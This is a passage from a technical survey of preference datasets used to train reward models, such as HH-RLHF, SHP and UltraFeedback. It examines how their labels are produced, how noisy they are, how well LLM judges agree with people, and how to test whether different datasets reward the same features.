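Shen and colleagues also retrained reward models after deliberately flipping some of the labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, a reward model built on Llama 2 7B kept 79% of its peak accuracy when trained on HH-RLHF and 93% when trained on UltraFeedback. The gap was smaller for two smaller models. It was only one point (93% against 94%) for the chat version of Llama 2, but that model had already been trained on part of HH-RLHF. Flipping labels also moved the models' predictions closer to 50%, and did so faster for HH-RLHF than for UltraFeedback.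 Shen and colleagues take this as a hint that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with. They may be right, but pairs of similar responses could have the same effect because they contain less information.

### SHP: which comment overtook which

Stanford documents SHP in a dataset card, the page that describes a dataset on its hosting site. Each example contains a Reddit post that asks a question and two comments that directly answer it. Readers voted individual comments up or down rather than comparing the two, and Stanford inferred a preference from the totals.

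A comment's score s is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. If t is the time of posting, the rule is:

$$A \succ B \quad\text{if}\quad t_A \ge t_B \ \text{ and }\ s_A > s_B$$

Older comments have had more time to collect votes, so a higher score for the older comment may only mean that more people saw it. If the newer comment has the higher score, a head start can't be the reason. SHP therefore leaves out pairs in which the older comment has the higher score.

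The numbered list of criteria in the SHP dataset card mistakenly requires the preferred comment to have been posted "no later than" the other one; it should be "no earlier than". Stanford explains the rule correctly earlier in the card, and the dataset records the delay in seconds from the other comment to the preferred one, which is never negative. In Stanford's sample entry, the preferred comment has a score of 340 against 166 and was posted two seconds later.

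The sample entry shows that a comment can get a high score without answering the question. The poster wants to separate the seeds from ten pounds of raspberries. The winning comment suggests an enzyme that breaks down the fruit. The losing comment, which has a score of 166, explains that raspberry stains on a dress will fade and jokes that photographs will soon be all that is left of them.

Stanford built SHP from posts on 18 forums, with topics from cooking to legal advice. Posts needed a score of at least 10 and comments at least 2. Stanford excluded edited posts, as well as comments by moderators or by the person who asked the question. This produced 385,563 pairs. Forums on engineering, cooking and baking supply 42% of them, while the heavily moderated history forum supplies less than 1%. One comment can appear in many pairs, so there are fewer independent judgments than pairs.

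SHP's label is based on comthe comments' scores, not their upvote ratios. The dataset has an upvote ratio field, but it gives the share of positive votes on the post that asked the question, not on the comments. A comment's score depends on the number of votes as well as the share that are positive. A comment with 300 upvotes and 100 downvotes has a score of 201 and 75% approval, while one with 90 upvotes and 2 downvotes has a score of 89 and 98% approval. If the first comment is newer, SHP records it as preferred.

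The score ratio, a separate field, is the winner's score divided by the loser's. It does not affect which comment wins. Stanford suggests using it to select clearer pairs for training, for example those in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score, and to report accuracy separately for close and lopsided pairs. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, used a similar filter when they added SHP to their reward model's training data. They kept only pairs with a ratio above 2, and at most five pairs per post, which left 198,556 pairs. The ratio is a crude filter, however, because this cutoff keeps a pair with scores of 5 and 2, which differ by only three votes, but excludes one with scores of 340 and 200, which differ by 140.

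The number of voters behind a label also affects how decisive it is. If each of 25 independent voters has a 60% chance of favoring A, the majority will favor A 85% of the time. Reddit's voters don't choose between pairs, so this is only an analogy, but more votes should make score comparisons more decisive too. A pair from a busy thread may have hundreds of votes and a pair from a quiet one only a few, so the scale of the labels varies even within SHP.

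Because of the timing rule, the winner in SHP is always the newer comment, except in a few pairs posted in the same second. Any trait that is more common in newer comments will therefore predict the label, even if voters don't care about it, and this could matter for reward models. Suppose 20% of the newer comments in these pairs refer to what others have already said, compared with 10% of the older ones, and voters don't care whether a comment does this. Only the newer comment does it in 18% of pairs (0.20 × 0.90), and only the older one in 8% (0.10 × 0.80). When just one of the two does it, the comment that does it wins 69% of the time (18/26). Real comments may or may not differ in this way, so it is probably worth checking before training on SHP.

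Stanford's dataset card doesn't report how often SHP's labels agree with independent judges. The closest measure it gives is the accuracy of a model trained on the data, which predicts the preferred comment in 72–73% of test pairs overall and in 65–80% on individual forums. Some feature of the text therefore predicts the votes, but the accuracy doesn't show whether that feature is helpfulness.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021), which Stanford asks users of SHP to cite, describes one way to look for bad labels. The method trains one model with the text and another without it, then compares the probabilities they assign to the recorded label. If the model that sees the text gives the label a much lower probability, the label may be wrong. This method found mislabeled sentences in a dataset about grammar. In SHP, it would probably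 flag some errors, but also many popular jokes.

### What votes measure besides quality

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt for a language model to judge which answer in an SHP pair readers are more likely to upvote. According to the prompt, people upvote answers for being helpful and relevant, or for being interesting and entertaining. This is a fair description of the label, so a reward model that learns the label well will not measure helpfulness alone.

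What counts as a good answer also depends on the forum. According to Stanford's dataset card, most SHP comments cite no sources, but the history forum is an exception because its moderators expect citations. A correct answer without sources might therefore do well on the baking forum but badly on the history forum. If so, the label probability would differ between parts of SHP, and treating the dataset as a single environment would hide that difference.

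Votes also influence later votes. This is hard to see in ordinary data, because a comment with many early upvotes may simply be good. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) therefore used a randomized experiment. Over five months, the researchers randomly raised the initial ratings of some comments on a news site and lowered those of others. MIT News reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments and that the researchers couldn't name the site for legal reasons, though Aral compared it to Reddit.

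The next person to see an artificially boosted comment was 32% more likely to rate it positively than the next person to see an untouched one. The effect lasted: boosted comments had final ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to end up with a very high rating. Comments with artificially lowered ratings attracted some extra negative votes, but also enough corrective positive votes that their final ratings were about the same as those of untouched comments.

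The effect could arise because a boosted comment attracts more voters or because it changes how people vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a blog post about the study, writes that the manipulation did bring in more voters but didn't seem to attract a different kind of person. Within the same subgroups of users, however, the share of positive votes changed, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. SHP's timing rule accounts only for how long a comment has been visible, so a newer comment that gets a lucky early upvote can still overtake an older one and be recorded as preferred.

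The 25% figure gives a rough idea of how many labels are at risk. If two equally good comments would each have reached a score of 100, but one gets an early boost of average size, that one ends at about 125, a score ratio of 1.25. Requiring a ratio of 2 would exclude that pair. But the effect on a single comment could be much larger than the average, and the experiment was run on a different site, which may not behave like Reddit did in the years SHP covers. Herding also depended on the topic, appearing in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. It is hard to say which group SHP's engineering and cooking questions resemble.

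Stanford warns in its SHP dataset card that the collective preference may not match what independent votes would have produced, and that models trained on SHP may not generalize to settings that combine individual preferences differently. For someone combining datasets, herding is probably less of a problem than voters' taste for entertainment, because herding mostly makes the label depend on luck, which is roughly a change of scale. A taste for entertainment changes the weights on features, and the weight on jokes also changes sign if another dataset's labelers dislike them, as those in HH-RLHF and PRISM seem to.

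### UltraFeedback: four ratings from one judge

Cui and colleagues wanted a large dataset without the cost of human raters, so they used GPT-4 as the rater instead. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and sent each one to four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. It included several sizes from the same model family so that one family's writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. This is a sensible way to stop a reward model from treating style as quality, and it changes the distribution of responses without changing the labels.

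Each model also received a randomly chosen principle, such as being truthful or helpful. One principle required the model to end its answer with a confidence percentage. Some responses therefore include a percentage that the user didn't ask for, which may have affected their ratings.

GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used written descriptions of the scores and had to give a reason for each rating. For instruction-following, a 1 means the response is irrelevant and a 5 means it meets all the requirements. Cui and colleagues showed GPT-4 all four responses to a prompt together so that it would apply consistent standards. But a response's rating can then depend on the other three. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this effect because it gives each response one score, whatever it is compared with.

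In one example from the paper, the user asked only for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4 gave its own short answer a 4 for instruction-following, on the grounds that it could have been more detailed, and gave a 5 to a much longer answer from Llama 2 70B that included a numbered list. A human in a hurry might well have preferred the short answer.

To get a single score, Cui and colleagues average the four ratings, giving each aspect the same weight. A response rated 2 for truthfulness and 5 on the other three aspects averages 4.25 and beats a response rated 4 on all four, but someone who cares mainly about accuracy would choose the second response. The averages move in steps of a quarter point, so one extra point on one aspect is enough to turn a tie into a win.

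In each pair, the response with the higher average rating is the preferred one. The four responses to each prompt make six possible pairs, or about 384,000 in total, but Cui and colleagues report 340,025. Ties probably account for most of the difference. When they trained their reward model, they kept some information about how close each pair was by requiring a bigger gap between the model's scores when the ratings were further apart. They had to normalize these gaps when they added other datasets because the rating scales didn't match.

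UltraFeedback also contains a second kind of label. In a separate step, GPT-4 critiqued each response individually and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. Cui and colleagues trained otherwise identical reward models on the averaged ratings and on the overall scores, adding the same other datasets to each. The models performed about equally on three test sets of human preferences, but on the fourth, WebGPT, the averaged ratings gave 65.2% accuracy and the overall scores 62.0%. GPT-4 judged the same responses both times, so even the form of the question makes some difference.

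The overall scores also contained errors. In late 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling software, reported that some responses with harsh critiques had the top score of 10, apparently because a bug had turned 1s into 10s. Argilla released a version with pairs based on the averaged ratings instead. A popular conversion from Hugging Face keeps only one pair per prompt, with the highest-scoring response as "chosen" and a random one of the other three as "rejected". A model described as trained on "UltraFeedback" may therefore have been trained on any of several sets of labels for the same responses.

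To check GPT-4's judgment, Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with each other. This isn't directly comparable with the 63% for HH-RLHF, because the students could declare a tie, so guesses would agree only a third of the time rather than half. Only 100 of the 400 pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the rest from other benchmarks.

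*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) checked the labels on a much larger scale by scoring both responses in every pair with a separate reward model. For UltraFeedback and three similar datasets, the reward model gave the higher score to the "chosen" response in only 70–80% of pairs. The paper concludes that wrongly ordered pairs are common and make the trained models worse.

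That conclusion is plausible, but the disagreement doesn't show whether GPT-4 or the reward model is wrong. If the two were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, the calculation used for HH-RLHF would give each an accuracy of 82–89%. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, since the reward model was trained on other preference datasets and may share GPT-4's tendencies. Shared mistakes count as agreement, so the true accuracy could be lower. Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second reward model and got similar results, so the pattern doesn't depend on one particular reward model.

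They also used the reward scores, among other signals, to select pairs for a cleaner dataset. This is a reasonable way to improve a training set, but it is risky before a test of invariance. If someone filters HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback with the same reward model and keeps only the pairs where it scores the preferred response higher, the remaining labels will agree much better across the datasets, mainly because they were all selected to match that model's scores.

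### Separating label differences from text differences

The three labeling mechanisms almost guarantee different scales, even if everyone involved agreed on what makes a good answer. An HH-RLHF label is usually one person's choice, an SHP label sums up many votes, and an UltraFeedback label comes from GPT-4, which applies the same written criteria every time. GPT-4 would probably repeat most of its labels if asked again, so its label probabilities should be closer to 0 or 1 than a single worker's. This alone makes exact invariance under log loss very unlikely. Whether the sources also weight features differently is a more important question, and the difference in scale doesn't answer it.

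That question is hard to answer from the datasets as they stand, because the text changes along with the judge. The differences can be sorted into label, prompt and response, but several belong in more than one category. In HH-RLHF, a worker's choice determines the next prompt, and early labels influenced later responses. In SHP, votes determine which pairs are included, and commenters may write with votes in mind. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judges the responses and also writes some of them. With four models drawn from 17, about 24% of prompts should have an answer from GPT-4. Cui and colleagues found that the GPT models had the highest ratings on every aspect, which could reflect better answers, GPT-4's preference for its own style, or both.

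Collecting new labels can partly separate these effects. It is easy to have GPT-4 or a group of paid workers judge pairs from all three datasets, but much harder to apply the original labeling methods to new pairs, because the HH-RLHF workers knew what they wanted from their own conversations, and SHP's Reddit votes came from a particular audience that could see the scores at the time.

The second column of the table marks what each difference affects.

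| | Affects | HH-RLHF | SHP | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Label | About 30 regular paid workers, plus a less regular group mostly for red teaming | Reddit users who chose to vote | GPT-4 |
| Question | Label | Which reply is more helpful and honest, or which is more harmful | None set; readers vote comments up or down | Ratings from 1 to 5 on four aspects |
| What the judge saw besides the pair | Label | The judge's own conversation | Current scores and other comments | The other two responses to the same prompt |
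| How a judgment became a label | Label, and which pairs remain | Weakest preferences dropped, the rest weighted equally | Newer comment wins if its score is higher; other pairs dropped | Higher average rating wins; some versions use the overall score |
| Prompts | Prompt, partly determined by earlier labels in HH-RLHF | Workers' messages and the chat so far | Posts from 18 forums | Six public prompt datasets |
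| Responses | Response, partly determined by labels in HH-RLHF and SHP | Closely related Anthropic models | Comments by people, with a score of at least 2 | Random draws from 17 models |
| Reported agreement | Label and response together | 63% with researchers | None | 59.7% with individual students, ties allowed; 70–80% with a reward model |
| Pairs | Neither | About 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for red teaming | 385,563 | 340,025 |

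### A checklist for other datasets

Most of the problems above come to light only when someone reads the documentation next to the data itself. For any other preference dataset, it is worth writing down:

1. **The exact release.** Record the file, the version and any filtering. Published sizes for HH-RLHF range from 91,000 pairs in Stanford's comparison table to about 162,000 in Anthropic's own counts.
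2. **The judges.** Record how many there were and how unevenly they shared the work, as well as where they came from.
3. **The question.** Copy its wording, and read some pairs to confirm that "chosen" means what it should.
4. **Everything the judge could see.** This includes other responses, other people's votes, and private knowledge of what the prompt's author wanted.
5. **The number of judgments behind each label.** Note how the team combined them, and keep vote counts or ratings if they are available.
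6. **The missing pairs.** Find out what happened to ties, weak preferences and pairs that the labeling rule couldn't decide.
7. **The origin of the prompts and responses.** Check whether earlier labels, or the judge itself, had any part in producing them.
8. **The agreement rate.** Record who agreed with whom, on which pairs, and how often they would have agreed by guessing.

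## Testing on the same pairs labeled twice

In a relabeling test, two label sources judge the same pairs, so the text stays fixed. Any difference in label probabilities beyond sampling error is then concept shift.

Having two sources label the same pairs is the only direct test of pair-level invariance, and it costs little when one of the sources is a language model. But nobody can rerun the original Reddit votes or HH-RLHF conversations, so the test often compares a substitute for one source with the recorded labels of another.

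### Running the test

1. Draw pairs at random from every dataset in question, and keep ties and weak preferences if the release includes them. Add some pairs in which features conflict, such as a longer response that is less accurate, because sources with different priorities will disagree most on those.
2. Give each source its original instructions to compare labeling mechanisms, or give all of them the same instructions to compare judges.
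3. Collect at least two independent labels per pair from each source. For a group of people, that means two different people. For a model, it means two separate samples.
4. Randomize which response comes first, and record the order.
5. Estimate how likely each source is to prefer A, for single pairs or for groups of similar pairs, and compare those probabilities.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of instructing the same models to label responses. GPT-4 matched the human labels on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs 79% of the time when it scored each response separately, but 56% when it saw both responses and picked one. The method made almost no difference on the helpfulness pairs.

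The last step requires probabilities because single votes, and even majorities, can be misleading. For one pair in *JudgeProfile* (2026), 15 of 21 language models picked response A, while 4 of 7 people picked response B. If every judge had the same chance of picking A, the share of models picking A would exceed the share of people by at least this much about 18% of the time.

Repeated labels are easy to get from models. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, sampled up to 50 judgments per pair from open models. For closed models, they read the probability of each answer from the model's output. Fifty human votes per pair would cost far too much, so with people it makes more sense to label many pairs a few times each and pool similar pairs. With one label per pair from each source, about 370 pairs of a given kind give an 80% chance of detecting a difference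 between 65% and 55%.

Some datasets contain several human votes per pair. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) list MultiPref and HelpSteer2 among the datasets where many pairs have split votes. They train their reward model on the share of annotators who prefer each response instead of the majority label. A relabeling test also needs these vote shares.

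### People and models on the same pairs

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to relabel 155,577 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Gemini's labels matched the visitors' 68.12% of the time. The researchers wanted the labels to train reward models on a mixture of human and synthetic data, not to test invariance.

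They used only single-turn conversations and left out ties. Gemini had to pick A or B and was prompted to take the user's perspective and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, detail and, where applicable, creativity. Like the HH-RLHF workers, Arena visitors judge answers to their own questions, so they may know things that Gemini could not. With this many pairs, the figure has a standard error of only about 0.1 percentage points, but it is hard to interpret.

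Other recent models agree with people at similar rates on similar data. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs from Chatbot Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment, after removing prompts with an objectively correct answer. The models agreed with people roughly 70% of the time.

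The same paper found that GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit votes only about 30% of the time on 10,418 pairs about academia and legal advice from SHP-2, a later version of SHP. Guessing would give 50%. Taken at face value, this means GPT-5.1 usually prefers the comment that Reddit users liked less, which would be the largest failure of invariance in the literature covered here.

The SHP-2 result is suspect, though. If the labels were accidentally reversed, the true agreement would be about 70%, the same as on the other datasets. Reversed labels would also reverse every apparent taste, so the differences in taste that Wedgwood and colleagues report don't rule out this error, even though some are plausible, such as Reddit users preferring shorter and more casual answers. Reading a few dozen pairs next to their vote counts would probably show whether the labels were reversed.

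Agreement also depends on how hard the pairs are. For *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score responses and turned the scores into preference pairs. Three annotators then judged a sample of the pairs, without the option of a tie. They agreed with GPT-4's labels on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. On harmlessness pairs from an older benchmark, RewardBench, they agreed with the existing labels 89.1% of the time. According to Zhou and colleagues, those pairs mostly contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, which makes the choice easier.

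### Interpreting 68% agreement

To judge whether 68% is high or low, we would need to know how often two Arena visitors agree with each other. The Arena data can't show this because each pair has only one visitor's vote. Suppose the answer is 65%, close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its workers. Suppose also that each person sides with the majority view with the same probability q on every pair. The same calculation as for HH-RLHF then gives:

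$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.65 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.77$$

Let m be the probability that Gemini's label matches the human majority. Its label then matches a random visitor's vote with probability mq + (1 − m)(1 − q). Setting this equal to 0.68 gives m ≈ 0.83. Under these assumptions, Gemini agrees with the majority more often than an individual visitor does. A model that always agreed with the majority would match only 77% of the votes.

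The result depends heavily on the assumed 65%:

| Assumed agreement between two people | How often one person sides with the majority | How often Gemini does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 91% |
| 65% | 77% | 83% |
| 70% | 82% | 79% |
| 80% | 89% | 73% |

The same 68% therefore makes Gemini look better than a typical visitor in the first two rows and worse in the last two. If two people agreed less than about 57% of the time, 68% would be impossible, because even a model that always picked the majority's choice would match fewer votes than that.

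The assumption that q is the same for every pair matters just as much. Suppose people favor one response by 92 to 8 in 43% of pairs and split evenly in the rest. Two people would still agree 65% of the time, but a model that picked the favorite in every 92-to-8 pair would match 68% of the votes. So a model with the 83% figure might oppose the majority on a sixth of all pairs, or it might never oppose a clear majority.

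People are also inconsistent with their own earlier labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and chose the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for preferences that were initially strong and 58.6% for slight ones. The sample is small, and a second answer of "about the same" seems to have counted as a change, but the result suggests that a good part of human disagreement comes from individuals labeling inconsistently.

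Invariance depends mostly on which pairs Gemini and the majority disagree on, which the raw agreement rate of 68% doesn't show. If Gemini opposes the majority on a random 17% of pairs, its labels are a noisier version of the majority view, and a reward model trained on them would learn roughly the same ranking. If the 17% are all pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, the reward model would learn to favor longer answers.

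### Order effects, ties and the choice of pairs

Many model judges are sensitive to the order of the responses. He et al. tested this by showing each pair in both orders. Average agreement with the human label rose from 63.03% to 69.30% when the response that people preferred moved from first place to second. In an extreme case, Llama 3.1 70B's agreement on pairs of summaries rose from 27.53% to 93.80%, which means it picked the second summary about 83% of the time. Its agreement averaged over both orders was 61%, which alone would have made it look like an ordinary, slightly noisy labeler.

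The direction of the effect is hard to predict. In the same experiment, Mistral 7B's agreement on harmlessness pairs fell from 73.75% to 53.25% when the preferred response moved to second place. In swap tests on summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked whichever summary came second in 273 pairs and whichever came first in 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the first response in most of its repeated judgments on 21 of 29 questions. Newer models are not reliably less biased. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second position in 794 of the *BayesJudge* pairs and the first in one, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, with 68 and 38. Anyone running a relabeling test should therefore measure the effect with their own model, prompt and data.

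A common mistake makes order effects much worse. Many preference files list the chosen response first, and if a script passes the pairs to a model in that order, a judge that favors second place will seem to disagree with people systematically. Random order prevents this, but it doesn't remove the effect entirely. We can see why by adding a term for order to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\Pr(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B) + b\,o\big)$$

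Here o is +1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second, and b is the strength of the order effect. Suppose A scores 1 point higher and b is −2. A then wins 27% of the time when it comes first and 95% when it comes second, or 61% on average. Without the order effect, it would win 73% of the time. Randomizing the order therefore makes a preference for a position look like noise. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders, instead of the probabilities, recovers the 73%. *DIAL* (2026) includes order as a variable in a model of this kind to estimate the order effect separately from how well the judges match people.

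Randomizing the order of responses also protects against careless annotators. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a volunteer chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. If the markdown response had always come first, this volunteer would have appeared to prefer markdown every time.

Dropping ties raises agreement because it removes the pairs that are hardest to call. If a quarter of all Arena votes had been ties, and Gemini received half credit for each, its agreement would fall from 68% to about 64%. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) shows how much filtering can raise agreement. It collected three to five judgments per pair and measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgments. It rose to 0.843 after keeping only the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropping pairs on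 which those three were still far apart, and to 0.878 after also dropping near-ties. Such filtering is reasonable when preparing training data, but the raw kappa is the useful one for testing invariance because the final figure mostly reflects the filtering.

A result also applies only to the kind of pairs tested. The Gemini labels allow a comparison with Arena visitors on Arena answers, but not with Reddit voters on cooking questions. A narrow set of pairs can also hide the reason for a difference. *Judging the Judges* used 30 pairs in which both responses had the same content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose. Two people agreed on 53% of the pairs, while four of five model judges nearly always chose the markdown. Formatting clearly affected the models' choices. But because the responses differed in nothing else, the test can't distinguish people who ignore formatting from people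 who are guessing.

### Separating noise from a systematic difference

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give a formula for how often two labelers should agree on a pair:

$$\Pr(\text{agree}) = \tfrac12 + 2\eta\,\big(p - \tfrac12\big)\big(p' - \tfrac12\big)$$

The first labeler judges a share η of pairs attentively and guesses on the rest. This labeler prefers A with probability p when attentive, and the second prefers A with probability p′. Agreement can therefore be low because the first labeler is careless, because the pair is a close call, or because the two labelers lean in opposite directions, but only opposite leanings can bring it below one half.

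Liu and colleagues recommend giving annotators some of the pairs twice. How often people repeat their own answers depends on how attentive and consistent they are, but not on whether others share their taste. Repeated pairs can therefore also help show whether an evenly split group is guessing or has conflicting tastes. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a model judge preferred stories written by reasoning models 98.3% of the time, while people preferred them 55.2% of the time. If people had the judge's taste plus random noise, they would have to be guessing on about 89% of the pairs. They more likely have real, conflicting tastes, and the study found that preferences varied a lot between annotators.

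The same reasoning leads to a simple check that uses only agreement rates. Let h₁ and h₂ be the agreement rates within each source, and c the rate between them. Then compute:

$$\rho = \frac{2c-1}{\sqrt{(2h_1-1)(2h_2-1)}}$$

If one source is just the other with some labels replaced by coin flips, ρ equals 1. A value well below 1 means the sources differ in some other way. Their majority labels may be opposite on some pairs, or one source's labels may be consistent on pairs where the other's are split.

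We need features to find out how the labels differ. In the made-up example below, one response in each pair is more accurate, and that response is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. Both model judges agree with people 60% of the time.

| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate response wins when it is longer | 85% | 75% | 83% |
| More accurate response wins when it is shorter | 65% | 60% | 40% |
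| Agreement within the source | 65% | 57% | 62% |
| Agreement with people | – | 60% | 60% |
| ρ | – | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Log-odds weight on accuracy | 1.18 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Log-odds weight on length | 0.56 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Judge 1 is close to what we would get by replacing 30% of the human labels with coin flips. Both of its weights are a little over 0.6 times the human weights, which is a change of scale. Judge 2 gives accuracy half the human weight and length almost twice the human weight. When the less accurate response is longer, Judge 2 usually picks it. With real data, we estimate the weights by fitting a separate logistic regression of the labels on the feature differences for each source. If the weights have the same signs and ratios across sources, the sources differ mainly in noise; otherwise, they reward different things.

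Maia Polo and colleagues model the difference between judges and humans more directly. They assume that the judge's score gap is the human gap times a number β, plus a weighted sum of feature differences. β accounts for the change of scale, and the weights account for what the judge over- or undervalues. They applied this model to six judges and 5,000 Arena conversations, combining 47 text features into groups. The judges differed significantly from humans on three groups. All six undervalued length and creativity and overvalued bold text. The differences were not significant on technical questions, though there was less data for these.

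The length result may partly come from the method, because the model doesn't account for errors specific to the judge. If such errors exist, the judge's score is an imperfect measure of human preference. Any feature that people like will then help predict their votes, and the judge will seem to undervalue that feature even if it favors it just as much as people do. Running a separate regression for each source avoids this problem.

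Other comparisons found the opposite for length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that two of its model judges strongly preferred longer responses, so a single correction for "length bias in model judges" won't work for every dataset. In the same study, people and models both preferred responses with more diverse citations, but the models' preference was stronger, which is close to a change of scale.

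The best evidence of a systematic difference is probably Wedgwood and colleagues' analysis of their three non-Reddit datasets, where overall agreement was an unremarkable 70%. They estimated the effect of each feature on each judge's choices while holding the other features constant. All three models favored responses that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embrace flexibility and uncertainty. People had the opposite preference, which random errors can't explain because they could weaken a preference but not reverse it. GPT-5.1 also chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did.

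## Testing without shared pairs by comparing what the labels reward

Most public preference datasets have no response pairs in common, so the relabeling test requires new labels. An indirect test uses the labels that already exist. We describe every pair by the same list of features, such as which response is longer or more informal, fit a regression of the labels on those features within each dataset, and compare the coefficients:

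$$\Pr(A \succ B \mid e) = \sigma\big(\beta_e \cdot z + \gamma_e\,\ell\big)$$

Here z contains the feature differences between A and B, ℓ is the difference in length, and the coefficients β and γ can vary with the dataset e. If the coefficients in two datasets differ only by a common multiple, that suggests a change of scale. If informality has a positive coefficient in one dataset and a negative one in the other, the labelers may have opposite tastes, or the datasets may only contain different prompts and responses.

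### How to get features and coefficients

Movva and colleagues made the most thorough version of this comparison, although they wanted to describe preference datasets rather than test invariance. They learned the features from the data instead of choosing them in advance. They converted each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct this difference from 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. This sparsity tends to make each feature represent one recognizable contrast, such as a response with emojis against one without.

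GPT-5 names each feature by reading five pairs in which the feature is strongly active and writing a short description. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response in each pair fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.

Finally, they fit a logistic regression for each feature, controlling for the difference in word count. They report the effect as a change in win rate, which is how often a response wins when it has more of the feature minus how often it wins when the other response has more. An effect of +7 points means that the response with more of the feature wins only about 53.5% of the time.

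The features capture much of what is predictable about the labels, but how much varies by dataset. Movva and colleagues measure prediction by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random win above a random loss, where 0.5 is guessing. In Arena, the 32 features reach 0.700 and a fine-tuned reward model reaches 0.716. In HH-RLHF, the features reach 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the features account for only about 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Two datasets could therefore have identical coefficients on all the named features and still reward different things.

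The study also leaves out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, so its results can't show whether the datasets reward correctness equally.

### What seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues analyzed Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit (from SHP-2), the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data for the Tulu 3 language models. Some of the larger or more telling effects, in percentage points and after controlling for length, are:

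| Dataset | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text, +19 | Refusing the request, −31; avoiding sexual content, −14 |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions, +36 | Prose instead of lists, −48; stressing sustainability, −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question, +7 | Engaging with violent or illegal requests, −14; uncertainty or deflection, −14 |
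| PRISM | An informative answer of several sentences, +44; neutral, formal tone, +9 | Declining to give an opinion on controversial topics, −14 |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice, +31; informal language or slang, +7 | A brief reply without substance, −12 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A definitive answer, +9 | Fulfilling a harmful request, −34 |
| Tulu 3 | A coherent, structured answer, +27; fulfilling requests that break content guidelines, +10 | A short, minimal response, −34 |

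The rows are not directly comparable because each dataset has its own autoencoder and therefore its own features. For example, "informal language" on Reddit may not be the opposite of "neutral, formal tone" in PRISM, even though it sounds like it. Movva and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis with features shared across datasets. They chose 12 general descriptions and sampled 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. For each pair, they had GPT-5-mini mark which response fit each description better, and then they repeated the regressions.

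Some features still have effects with opposite signs in different datasets. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and in Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helps a lot in Arena but hurts in PRISM, where it has the largest effect of any of the 12 features. A critical stance helps on Reddit and hurts in Community Alignment. When the signs differ, Reddit and Arena tend to share one sign, and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment tend to share the other.

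Two preferences appear consistently, one for direct, on-topic answers and one for structured formatting over paragraphs of prose. The evidence for formatting is less uniform than for directness. In PRISM, the feature for answers "without lists or step-by-step instructions" has an effect of +5. In Community Alignment, which identifies individual annotators, they disagree more about prose versus lists than about any other feature, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer prose. A different mix of annotators could change the formatting coefficient considerably even if the instructions stayed the same.

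Features with a predictable sign also help catch reversed labels. GPT-5.1 agreed with 30% of SHP-2 votes, which looked like a labeling mistake. In Movva and colleagues' copy of SHP-2, brief replies without substance lose and direct, substantive ones win, so the labels in that copy are probably not reversed.

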